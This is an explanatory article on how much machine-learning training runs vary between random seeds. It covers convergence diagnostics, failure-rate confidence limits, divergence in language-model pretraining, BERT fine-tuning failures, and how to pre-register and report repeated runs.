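Statisticians face the same problem when they simulate a Markov chain, a random walk whose positions eventually follow a probability distribution that they can't calculate directly. They have to decide when the walk has gone on long enough. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler*, showed that judging this from one walk can be badly misleading.

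Their example was a 100 by 100 Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site on a grid points up or down and neighbouring sites tend to agree. The simulation went through the grid repeatedly, redrawing each site at random with probabilities that depended on its neighbours. After each pass it recorded how strongly neighbouring sites agreed, on a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means all sites point the same way. The theoretical long-run average is near 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

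The first simulation started from random directions. Over the first 500 steps, its curve appeared to level off after about 300, but the next 1,500 steps showed that it had still been rising. By step 2,000 it looked settled again. A second simulation, started with all sites aligned, also looked settled by step 2,000, but at a higher level. Both were still converging to the same distribution, but neither curve alone showed this.

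Gelman and Rubin stress that this case is not unusual, since the distribution has a single peak and is roughly normal, and the simulation is simply slow. In a comment on another paper, Gelman and Rubin (1992) argue that more sophisticated analysis of a single sequence can't solve the problem in general, because a sequence can have long-range dependence that can't be detected from that sequence alone. The correlation formula above has the same limitation, because it needs a value for ρ, and an estimate from 20 epochs will miss any drift that takes 200.

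Their remedy, which they develop further in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992), is to run m simulations from widely scattered starting points, discard the first half of each and compare two quantities over the remaining n steps. W is the average variance within a simulation, and B/n is the variance between the m simulation means. In simplified form, they calculate

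V = ((n − 1)/n) · W + (1 + 1/m) · B/n

and report √(V/W), which they call the potential scale reduction. It approaches 1 as the simulations come to agree. With a single simulation there is no B to calculate.

For four training runs with τ = 2, ω = 1 and 20 independent epochs each, typical values are W = 1 and B/n = 4.05, so the ratio is about 2.5. If τ were zero, it would be about 1.01. A researcher would easily see this difference, even though each of the four curves might look equally flat.

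The analogy with training is limited because the simulations must all converge to one distribution if they run long enough, whereas training runs have no such guarantee. Gelman and Rubin outline the proof for simulations, where a high ratio therefore means that the runs were too short. Training runs with different seeds can stay at different levels permanently, particularly when the learning rate falls to zero. A high ratio is then a property of the training recipe, and more training may not lower it.

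The starting points differ too. Gelman and Rubin recommend starts that are more spread out than the target distribution, to expose slow movement. Someone who wants to know how often a recipe succeeds should draw seeds the way its users will, because extreme starts would give the wrong success rate.

A high ratio can be harmless. If runs differ by only τ = 0.2 points, but a low learning rate has reduced the fluctuations to ω = 0.02, the ratio for four runs is about 11, yet all the runs might comfortably meet the required level. For training, it makes more sense to compare τ with the differences that matter to the user than with ω.

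### Do noisy checkpoints imply noisy seeds?

A single run could still be informative if ω and τ tended to rise and fall together. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for this relationship in language models with about a billion weights. They trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and tested them on a range of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

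For each benchmark, one study measured the standard deviation of the score over the last 20 checkpoints of a run. It also averaged the scores of those 20 checkpoints within each run and measured how much the averages varied between runs with different starting weights and between runs with different data orders. It divided each measure of variation by the mean score. The variation within a run correlated strongly with the variation across starting weights (R² = 0.82) and across data orders (R² = 0.86). The study concluded that the last checkpoints give a reasonable estimate of noise without extra training.

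Each point in this correlation is a benchmark, so the result means that, for one type of model, benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds. This is useful to Heineman and colleagues, who wanted to find out which benchmarks can distinguish good models from bad ones. It doesn't show that recipes with smooth curves have reproducible results, because that would require comparing many recipes.

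A high correlation also does not mean that the two spreads are equal. Suppose that three benchmarks have checkpoint standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 points and seed standard deviations of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. R² is exactly 1, but error bars for the variation between seeds would be three times too small if they were based on the checkpoint standard deviations.

A strong correlation alone doesn't establish how big τ is, because it could arise even if the run effect were zero on every benchmark. An average of 20 checkpoints still contains some of the fluctuation, about 0.22ω if the checkpoints are independent and 0.59ω if neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8. The averages of different runs would then differ in proportion to ω, so benchmarks with a large ω would also show a large "seed" spread.

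Dividing by the mean score probably strengthens the correlation too, because a benchmark on which the models score 2% will have a large relative spread by either measure. In a related model with 1.5 billion weights, the relative standard deviation of the last 30 checkpoints' scores ranged from 0.004 on a test of everyday physical reasoning to 0.539 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When values cover such a wide range, R² can be high even if the prediction for a given benchmark is off by a factor of two or three.

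Even ω takes many checkpoints to measure well. Heineman and colleagues took the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights and checked how well smaller samples reproduced their standard deviation. Samples of five came within 20% of it at most about half the time on every benchmark. Samples of twenty were adequate for most benchmarks, but for the average over all tasks they came within 20% only 8% of the time. We would expect such a low rate if a single abnormal checkpoint among the 30 accounted for nearly all of the variance.

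A researcher could make better use of this relationship by training several small models with different seeds, calculating τ/ω for the benchmark in question, and multiplying the large run's ω by that ratio to estimate the large model's τ. This assumes the ratio is similar at both sizes, which is a weaker assumption than that τ equals ω but still needs testing.

### Predicting the spread from one error rate

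For some image classifiers, a single run can reveal much of the spread in test scores without analyzing the run's fluctuations. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs.

Jordan first tested whether lucky seeds stay lucky on new data by dividing the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing a lucky seed would be almost useless. After only four epochs of training, however, runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other.

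The explanation is that, after long training, networks make nearly independent errors on different images. Suppose that a share εᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimates that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, varies by only 0.033 points. For the four-epoch runs, the estimate is 0.52 points.

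This formula requires many runs, since one run doesn't reveal εᵢ. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a version that needs only the overall error rate. It relies on a property called class-wise calibration: of the images that a share q of the runs assign to class 1, a share q really belong to class 1. Consider such an image. If it belongs to class 1, which has probability q, a run gets it wrong with probability 1 − q. If it belongs to class 2, which has probability 1 − q, a run gets it wrong with probability q. The average error rate is therefore

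q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

In both cases the variance of the error over runs is q(1 − q), exactly half the average error rate. Averaging over n images with independent errors gives

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / (2n)

With a 6% error rate on 10,000 images, the predicted standard deviation is 0.17 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Its predictions closely matched the measured spreads (R² = 0.996).

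So one run can indeed predict how much the test scores of other runs will vary, but the prediction rests on an assumption about those runs. Jordan's full formula has a second term:

variance of the test score = error rate / (2n) + (1 − 1/n) · variance of the true error rate

The short version drops the second term, the variation in real quality between runs, because it was small in these experiments. That variation matters most to someone asking whether a recipe is reliable, and a single run can't show whether it is small enough to drop.

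In some of Jordan's other experiments, a method that predicts only the variation due to the limited test set would have missed a large difference in reproducibility between two models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase-recognition task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 and 2.08 points. Subtracting the variances shows that the limited test set contributed about 0.8 points for both models, so the method would make them look equally reproducible.

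With more than two classes, the error rate gives only a lower bound on the variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation must therefore be at least 0.075 points, which is half the measured value. Training setups with similar error rates can also differ in variance. In another of Jordan's experiments, removing 80% of the training images and removing data augmentation each reduced mean accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images.

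Real differences between runs also appear when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. Their estimated true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. A training recipe can therefore give consistent results on its own test set but noticeably less consistent results on a user's data.

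### The case for nearly identical curves

Benning and Döring (2026) prove in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension* that, under certain assumptions, the loss curves of different runs become practically identical as the number of weights grows. They write that there is no need to repeat training with the same settings, because one run is representative.

The theorem treats the loss as a random surface over N weights. The heights of the surface at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and its statistical properties stay the same under any rotation or reflection, so that no direction in weight space is special. The training algorithm builds each new set of weights from the starting weights and the gradients so far. Ordinary gradient descent works like this, and so do common versions with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step. If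 Xₙ is the set of weights after n steps, there are fixed numbers f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, such that for every margin ε > 0

the probability that |loss(Xₙ) − fₙ| > ε approaches 0 as N grows

The same numbers apply to every surface drawn from the same distribution, and to every starting point of a given length, as long as the starting point doesn't depend on the surface.

The length of the gradient gives some intuition for this. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) notes that, on a simple surface of this kind, the slopes in the N directions at a given point are independent and have the same variance. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared slopes, and its relative standard deviation is √(2/N), which is 14% for 100 weights and 0.09% for 2.3 million. With so many directions, chance differences average out, and the first step lowers the loss by almost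 the same amount from any random start.

Benning and Döring illustrate the theorem with a network of about 2.3 million weights. They trained it on MNIST ten times with each of three optimisers, and the ten loss curves for each optimiser were approximately equal over 120 steps. The theorem does not cover one of the optimisers, Adam, because it rescales the step for each weight separately. The similarity of Adam's curves suggests that the effect may extend to optimisers the theorem does not cover.

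But the theorem's assumptions leave out much of what can go wrong in practice. Benning and Döring acknowledge that no such theorem can hold for every function with many weights. Their counterexample starts with a one-dimensional function on which the outcome depends on the starting point. A loss over N weights can follow that function along one direction and stay constant along all the others, so the outcome still depends on the starting point however large N is. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming symmetry, but a real network might have a few directions that affect the loss much more than the rest.

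The theorem also holds the number of steps fixed as the number of weights grows. It doesn't establish how many weights are enough for a run of 78,000 steps, or whether small differences build up over such a run. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment shows that small differences can build up, at least for a while.

The result concerns only the loss, and runs with identical loss curves can still differ in their answers and other measures. The theorem also assumes a fixed loss surface, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour determines its later training data.

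A large number of weights isn't enough to make runs agree. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model had about 36 billion weights, and its scores still varied widely between seeds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the researchers measured accuracy and started from an already trained model. But it does mean that even with a large model, someone has to run a particular recipe more than once to find out whether it behaves as the theorem describes.

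### When single runs mislead

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) document a case at the other extreme in *A Tale of Two Variances*. They trained networks to predict a number together with a measure of uncertainty, using between 10 and 2,000 examples from six data sets, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They scored the networks with CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), which measures how far a predicted probability distribution is from the observed value.

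One study separated evaluation noise from the variation between trained models, and found that the differences between methods came mainly from the variation between models.

The worst case was a single network that learned its own uncertainty, trained on data about bicycle hire in Seoul. At one training size, a single run typically missed the average of the repeated runs by 93.6%, and only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of it. On a robot-arm data set, the largest typical miss was 40.4%, and the lowest share of runs within 10% was 14.0%.

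These peaks didn't occur at the smallest training sizes. On the robot data, the variance of that network's scores was highest at 500 examples, even when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 of the repetitions. The result of a single run was therefore less trustworthy at 500 examples than at 100, and a researcher who measured the spread at 100 would have been wrong to assume that it would shrink from there.

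The method mattered as much as the amount of data. For networks that estimated uncertainty from many predictions with dropout left on, the spread shrank smoothly as the training set grew. Changing the loss function of the unstable networks also removed much of the irregularity. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the original loss function contributes to the problem, though they don't claim to have fully explained it.

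Every repetition of the experiment drew a new training set as well as new random starting weights, and with a few hundred examples the choice of examples can matter a lot. Retraining on one fixed data set might produce a smaller spread. The results therefore show that a single score can be a poor guide to a method, but not how much of the variation comes from the seed.

Zhan and colleagues recommend concentrating repeated runs at training sizes where the variance is high, since the variance at a given size closely tracks the error of a single run. That relationship is nearly true by definition, because the typical error of one run is the standard deviation over runs. The advice is sensible for planning a second round of experiments, but it doesn't help someone who has only one run, because measuring the variance takes repeated runs.

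Jordan's results are compatible with these. Jordan's most reproducible networks trained for a long time on 50,000 images with a well-tuned recipe, while the least reproducible ones here had little data and an unstable loss function. It is hard to know which case a new recipe resembles. A score that is still rising steeply is a warning that other runs may differ, since Jordan's networks differed much more after four epochs than after 64. Once the score levels off, short training is no longer a concern, but little data or an unstable loss function could still make runs differ.

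### What one seed can support

People often have to report results from one seed. Verma offers a rule based on experience with reinforcement learning on a small computing budget. Under this rule, a single seed can support a measurement if other data from the same trial limit how far off the measurement could be, but it can't support a claim that training slightly improved accuracy or that a method is stable across runs.

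In speculative decoding, a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. Verma's example of an acceptable measurement is the average number of guesses that the main model accepts. This number varied little from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and results differed by only 1.6 percentage points across settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Verma used the larger of two bounds, one from resampling the prompts and one from comparing the settings, and put the uncertainty at about ±2 points.

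The decomposition explains why this works. The models were already trained, so a new seed would change only the random choices made during the test, and the scatter of results across the many prompts shows how much those choices matter. If the claim had been about a training method, each new seed would have produced a new model, and the scatter across prompts could not have shown how different that model would be.

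Verma reported from one seed that compressing a model's weights to four bits caused no loss of quality, but later withdrew the claim because it did not hold up over several seeds. Another result failed to reproduce because a software library had changed. It is therefore worth checking that two runs used the same versions of the model, the libraries and the evaluation script before attributing a discrepancy to the seed.

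### Runs too expensive to repeat

Variation between runs is hardest to measure for the largest language models, because almost nobody can afford to train one twice just for that purpose. Developers sometimes report instead that pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, finished without a loss spike. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, from which a run may or may not recover.

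Such a report shows that the recipe can work at that scale, which is useful because some problems appear only in large models or after very long training. It also gives some evidence about the near future of the same run. If spikes occur at a constant rate, a million steps without one are good evidence that the next ten thousand will have none, but much weaker evidence about another million-step run. The run is one success in one attempt at the whole recipe, so the recipe's failure rate could still be high.

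Engineers may have kept the curve stable by restarting the run from an earlier checkpoint, skipping batches that caused trouble or lowering the learning rate by hand. Someone who follows only the published settings may then get a different result. The team may also have tried three times and published only the run that finished, in which case the curve omits the failed attempts. A report that lists restarts, manual changes and earlier attempts is therefore much more informative than the curve alone.

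Two substitutes can provide some of the missing information. One is to repeat the recipe with smaller models. This still takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 GPU hours to train 20 models with a billion weights each. But it covers whole runs, from the random starting weights to the end, so it can reveal failures at any stage.

Variation among small runs may not predict variation among large ones. In Jordan's fine-tuning experiment, the spread in true accuracy was ten times as large for the larger version of BERT as for the smaller one, so repeating runs of only the smaller version would have given false reassurance. Fehlauer and colleagues found the reverse for a different measure, as the predictions of their smallest models stayed further apart than those of larger ones. Repeating runs at several sizes and looking for a trend is safer, but Zhan and colleagues found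 peaks as they varied the amount of data, which shows that a trend can break between measured points.

The other substitute is to copy the large run at some checkpoint and continue it several times with different data orders. Each copy needs the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, and should follow the original learning-rate schedule. Otherwise the copies may differ from the main run for reasons unrelated to the seed. If the parts of the run effect that arise before and after the branching point are independent, the variance divides into

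τ² = τ²(before) + τ²(after)

The continuations show only the variance that arises after the branching point. If three quarters of the variance arises before it, the standard deviation among the continuations will be half that among independent runs.

Branching earlier captures more of the variance but takes more computation. Five continuations of the last fifth of a run take as much computation as one extra full run, while five that start after the first tenth take as much as four and a half. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, the final spread shrank as the variation started later, so late branches would have underestimated it, though large language models may behave differently.

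The two substitutes can also be combined. A team could train several small models in full, branch each of them at the same relative point, and measure what share of the total spread the branches capture. It could then branch the large run at that point and use the share to scale up the spread among its branches. This assumes that the share is about the same for the large model, which the team can partly check by comparing two or three small sizes. But the large run's branches all start after it has already got through early training, so they can't show how often other seeds would fail before that point.

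## How many successful runs does it take to call a method reliable?

Measuring reliability requires complete runs from different seeds, and the number of runs depends on the failure rate the user can accept. A method that fails a quarter of the time could still succeed ten times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row.

### Failure as a separate outcome

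The failure rate f is 1 − p, where p is the probability that a new run succeeds. Some failed runs diverge, meaning the loss rises sharply and stays high. Others collapse, losing most of what they had learned, and some never perform better than chance.

An average score can hide failed runs. A method that scores 81% on every run has the same mean as one that scores 90% on nine runs out of ten and 0% on the tenth. A plot of one good run from the second method would look better than a plot of any run from the first.

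Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*. They train an image that accompanies every question and leave the model's weights unchanged. With one model of about two billion weights, three runs with different seeds scored 27.4%, 47.3% and 47.6% on school mathematics problems. The lowest-scoring run never learned the answer format. The mean was 40.8%, more than six points away from every run's score.

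### What a series of successes rules out

Suppose that n independent runs all succeed. With a failure rate of f, this happens with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of f at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n runs succeed and n is at least 20, the 95% upper confidence limit on the method's failure rate is roughly 3/n. At any higher failure rate, n successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

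| Successful runs, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a recipe failing 1 time in 5 passes | Chance that a recipe failing 1 time in 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | under 0.01% | 5% |

One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because even a method that fails 95% of the time succeeds once in 20 attempts on average. Machine-learning papers often use three seeds, but a method that fails one time in five still succeeds on all three 51% of the time.

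The limit is not a best guess of the failure rate, and it can seem too pessimistic to someone who has used similar recipes for years. That experience can count as evidence. If 20 earlier runs of a nearly identical recipe all succeeded, three new successes make 23, and the limit falls to 12%. But this calculation assumes that the old and new recipes have the same failure rate. If the change being tested causes failures, the 20 earlier runs are irrelevant.

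A zero-failure test can also reject a good recipe. One with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the test allows one failure, it needs 93 runs for the same 5% limit, and the good recipe then passes 76% of the time. Comparing the average scores of two methods is a different problem and may take more or fewer runs.

### Language models that diverge

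The largest recent experiment on failure rates studied random text in training data. Web pages contain strings such as hash codes, which language model developers often suspect of causing the problem when a large run diverges. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights on it.

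The researchers trained every setting with 20 seeds and reported the share of runs that diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. A nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms. A rise of 0.5 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about 39%.

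One figure shows four runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, all with 15% noise and differing only in the seed. Two of the runs diverge. One of the stable runs has sharp spikes, but its loss recovers quickly and keeps falling. A team that did only one of these runs might have called the recipe stable or unstable, depending on the seed. Even all four give a poor estimate of the failure rate, since two failures in four runs are compatible with rates from 7% to 93%.

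Random noise tokens from a set of only five caused more divergence than those from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and inserting noise between the real tokens did more harm than overwriting them. Which five tokens the researchers chose made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the model's width and depth, using the most harmful kind of noise. More noise led to more divergence, and larger models diverged more often at the same noise level. Depth mattered much more than width. Making a ten-layer model four times as wide had a limited effect, although it grew from 540 million to 3.4 billion weights. Going from 5 to 35 layers made training much less stable, even though the 35-layer model had only 2.5 billion weights. That model diverged in 15% of runs with just 5% noise.

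Three failures in 20 runs is a failure rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. If it is 15%, a three-run check would show no failures 61% of the time.

On clean data, none of the 20 runs at each model size diverged, so the failure rate for each size is probably below 14%, though it could still be above zero. Comparing the clean and noisy runs also gives only weak evidence that 5% noise harms the 35-layer model. If noise made no difference, three failures among 40 runs would all fall in the noisy half about 12% of the time. The stronger evidence that noise causes divergence comes from the wider set of results, including another series, with 540 million weights, in which no run diverged at 30% noise and all 20 did at 70%.

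The paper lists eleven dense model shapes, so combining their clean runs would give 220 runs and an upper limit of 1.4% on the average failure rate across shapes. A single shape could still fail much more often. If one shape failed 13% of the time and the other ten never failed, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no failures in all 220 runs. The results with noise suggest that the deepest model is the most likely weak point.

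Zhang and colleagues also found a measurement that can reveal an unstable setting even when taken from a stable run. Attention logits are the raw scores that determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. On noisy data, if the largest logit in a run exceeded about 1,800 at step 1,000, at least one of the 20 seeds in that setting diverged. Only some of the stable runs in these settings crossed the threshold, so a run below it can still belong to an unstable setting. When a high learning rate caused the instability, the threshold was about 4,000.

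Normalising the vectors behind these scores stopped every divergence, even at 70% noise. Failures fell from 20 in 20 runs to none, which is very strong evidence that normalisation works, but the upper limit on the remaining failure rate is still 14%.

Training can also go wrong without added noise. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy, while none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes did. Three runs picked at random from those ten would miss both bad ones 47% of the time. The observed rate of one bad run in five has a 95% interval from 3% to 56%.

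The two bad runs differed from the others in the statistics of their weights long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from these statistics, and stopping a bad run that late would save little computation.

### Fine-tuning runs that never learn

Fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, can fail in a similar way. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned its large version 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. On the three smaller tasks, some runs scored about the same as always giving the most common answer would. On two of these tasks, the scores formed two separate peaks, one of them made up of failed runs.

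For each smaller task, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the final layer with 25 data orders, making 625 runs. These runs are not fully independent, because each set of starting weights appears in 25 of them and some sets did consistently worse than others. The formula above assumes independence, so the 625 runs give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than 625 independent runs would.

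Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, defined a failed run as one whose final accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer. In the failed runs on RTE, a text-implication task, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving both answers equal probability. The curves were flat because the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished and the model had learned nothing.

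The study compared three recipes with 25 seeds each. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0. On RTE, always giving the most common answer scores 53%.

| Recipe | RTE: mean | RTE: standard deviation | RTE: best run | CoLA: mean | CoLA: standard deviation | CoLA: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT recipe | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
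| Mixout, an earlier remedy | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 | 51.9 | 20.9 | 64.0 |
| Mosbach and colleagues' recipe | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the original recipe had a smaller standard deviation than Mixout, but its average run did worse than always giving the most common answer. The standard deviation can be small because nearly all the runs fail. On CoLA, the best runs of the three recipes were within 1.3 points of one another, so reporting only the best run would have hidden the difference between the recipes. Six runs scoring 0 and 19 scoring 60 would give the original recipe's mean and standard deviation on CoLA, which suggests that about a quarter of its runs may have failed.

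The new recipe used smaller updates at the start and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. Mosbach and colleagues also tested the common explanation that small data sets cause the failures. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples, and many more runs failed when they kept training for three epochs. When they trained on the smaller sets for the original number of steps, only one of 25 runs failed on CoLA and none failed on the other two tasks. The number of training steps therefore mattered more than the amount of data.

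Newer models have not removed the problem, as the low run in Chudoba and colleagues' experiment shows.

### Collapse after a long healthy stretch

Some runs fail only after they have learned the task. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way to speed up reinforcement learning, in which one copy of a language model generates answers while another learns from them. The copies synchronise only at intervals, so the learner trains on answers from a slightly outdated model. The paper defines collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in average training reward, with validation accuracy as supporting evidence.

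With a model of about 3 billion weights and 32 updates between synchronisations, they found:

| Learning rate | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | 320 |
| 0.00000008 | no collapse in about 1,400 |

In the first four rows, the learning rate times the number of updates before collapse is always 0.000032. Halving the rate therefore doubled the time to collapse, which could appear to fix the instability in a short experiment. Unstable runs could improve on both training and validation problems before losing those gains.

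Training more seeds can't make up for runs that are too short. Song and colleagues tried three seeds, and all three collapsed at the same recorded times, although the times were recorded only to the nearest synchronisation. A team that used a learning rate of 0.0000001 and stopped at 300 updates could have trained 59 seeds and probably seen them all succeed. The 5% limit on the failure rate would have been correct for runs of 300 updates but badly wrong for runs of 400.

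Song and colleagues trained at the lowest rates for more than twice the number of updates at which the pattern predicted a collapse, and saw none. This is good evidence that lowering the rate prevented the collapse rather than delaying it. But they trained only one seed per rate for that long, and separate three-seed checks stopped at 500 updates.

Other recent work describes similar failures:

- In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady between about steps 60 and 120. The gradients then exploded and training collapsed. The probability that the model gave to correct answers had already been falling during the healthy-looking stretch.
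- Verma describes runs that were stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapsed. The learning rate had stayed at its peak while the model's answers became less varied.
- *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained reasoning models to give shorter answers. One setting was stable in one run but collapsed midway through training from a different initialisation.

A failure rate should therefore be reported with the training length. If runs fail at a constant rate over time, a 5% failure rate over 10,000 steps becomes 9.75% over 20,000. The increase can be much steeper if runs collapse late, because the risk may be close to zero for hundreds of steps and then rise sharply. In the noisy-data experiments, the researchers compared settings using a learning-rate schedule meant for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, so the results don't measure failures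 later in the schedule either.

Successful runs are also evidence of reliability only under the conditions tested. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The three performed about equally well when undisturbed, but one brief spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse irreversibly, while the other two kept learning. Repeating the undisturbed PPO runs would not have revealed this weakness.

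### Defining failure before looking

To count failures, one needs a rule that says which runs failed. Published rules differ a great deal:

| Source | A run fails if |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, on noisy data | the loss stays more than 0.5 nats above its minimum for 600 steps |
| Mosbach and colleagues | final accuracy is no better than always giving the most common answer |
| *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* | accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps and the reasoning becomes very short |

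The same run can succeed under one of these rules and fail under another. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane et al., 2026) describes training several models to write Nepali in Latin letters. In one run, the validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps and later recovered. This run might count as a success under a rule based on final accuracy, but it could count as a failure under a rule based on the loss if the recovery took too long.

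Pant and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its validation loss after step 500 ever exceeded 1.5 times its best earlier value. They disclose that they wrote this rule after seeing the run's test scores. The rule may well be sensible, but someone who already knows the scores can choose a rule that removes an inconvenient run or keeps a flattering one.

A rule written in advance for deciding whether a run has diverged should state the measure, the threshold, how long a run must stay beyond it and how long training lasts. It should also cover runs that end early. A rule with a minimum duration will miss runs that diverge too close to the end of training. For example, a run that diverges 500 steps before the end can't meet a 600-step requirement. Training a little longer or adding a condition on the final score can catch these runs.

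Researchers often need a few trial runs to choose sensible thresholds. They can then fix the rule and apply it to new runs, and only those new runs should count towards n. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used four collapsed runs to set the thresholds for a rule that warns of an approaching collapse, and did not change them afterwards. On new data, the rule caught all three collapses of the type it was designed for, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy settings. By the zero-failure formula, three detections out of three leave an upper limit of 63% on the share of collapses that the rule would miss.

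### Why failed seeds must stay in the count

Suppose a team keeps training until it has three good runs and publishes only those. It will report three successes out of three whether the recipe fails 1% of the time or 80%, so readers can't infer the failure rate from the result. At 80%, the team would need 15 runs on average, and the 12 failures would go unreported. Readers could estimate the failure rate if the team also reported the total number of runs.

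Dropping failures also distorts the other statistics. Chudoba and colleagues kept their failed run and explained what had gone wrong. Without it, their mean would have risen from 40.8% to about 47.5% and the standard deviation would have fallen from 11.6 points to 0.2, making the recipe look almost perfectly reproducible.

Pant and colleagues left the diverged run out of their main results but listed all 13 training runs in an appendix, so readers can still count it. The diverged run was one of four runs of its model, and one failure in four runs is compatible with failure rates from about 1% to 81%. It used the same seed as an earlier run that trained normally, so the seed alone did not cause the failure.

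Researchers can safely exclude a run that failed for a reason unrelated to how training was going, such as a power cut. Running out of memory or time may be related, because a model that has started to produce endless answers uses more of both.

Restarting failed runs is a legitimate way to get a good model. If one run in five fails and validation data always expose the failure, a procedure that allows up to three attempts fails only 0.8% of the time and needs 1.24 runs on average. Dodge and colleagues similarly recommend starting many seeds, stopping the weak ones early and continuing the rest. On one task, with enough computing power for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only 11 after 30% of training.

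If failed runs are restarted, the reliability claim applies to the whole procedure, including the restarts, as it does with early stopping. Restarting takes little extra compute when failures appear early, as they often did with BERT, but a collapse near the end of a long pretraining run wastes almost as much compute as a complete run uses.

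## How should repeated runs be analysed and reported?

Before the first run, the researcher should write down how many runs there will be, which random choices will differ between them, which checkpoint will be used for the final score, and what counts as a failed run. The researcher should then keep every run, plot every curve, and report the final scores, their spread and the number of failures.

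### Writing the plan

The number of runs, like the failure criterion, needs to be set in advance. Suppose two recipes are equally good, and a team compares them with a test that finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the team repeats the test on all the runs so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, it will report a false difference about 19% of the time. Some tests are designed to allow early checks, but they use a stricter threshold at each check, and the team has to choose the schedule of checks in advance.

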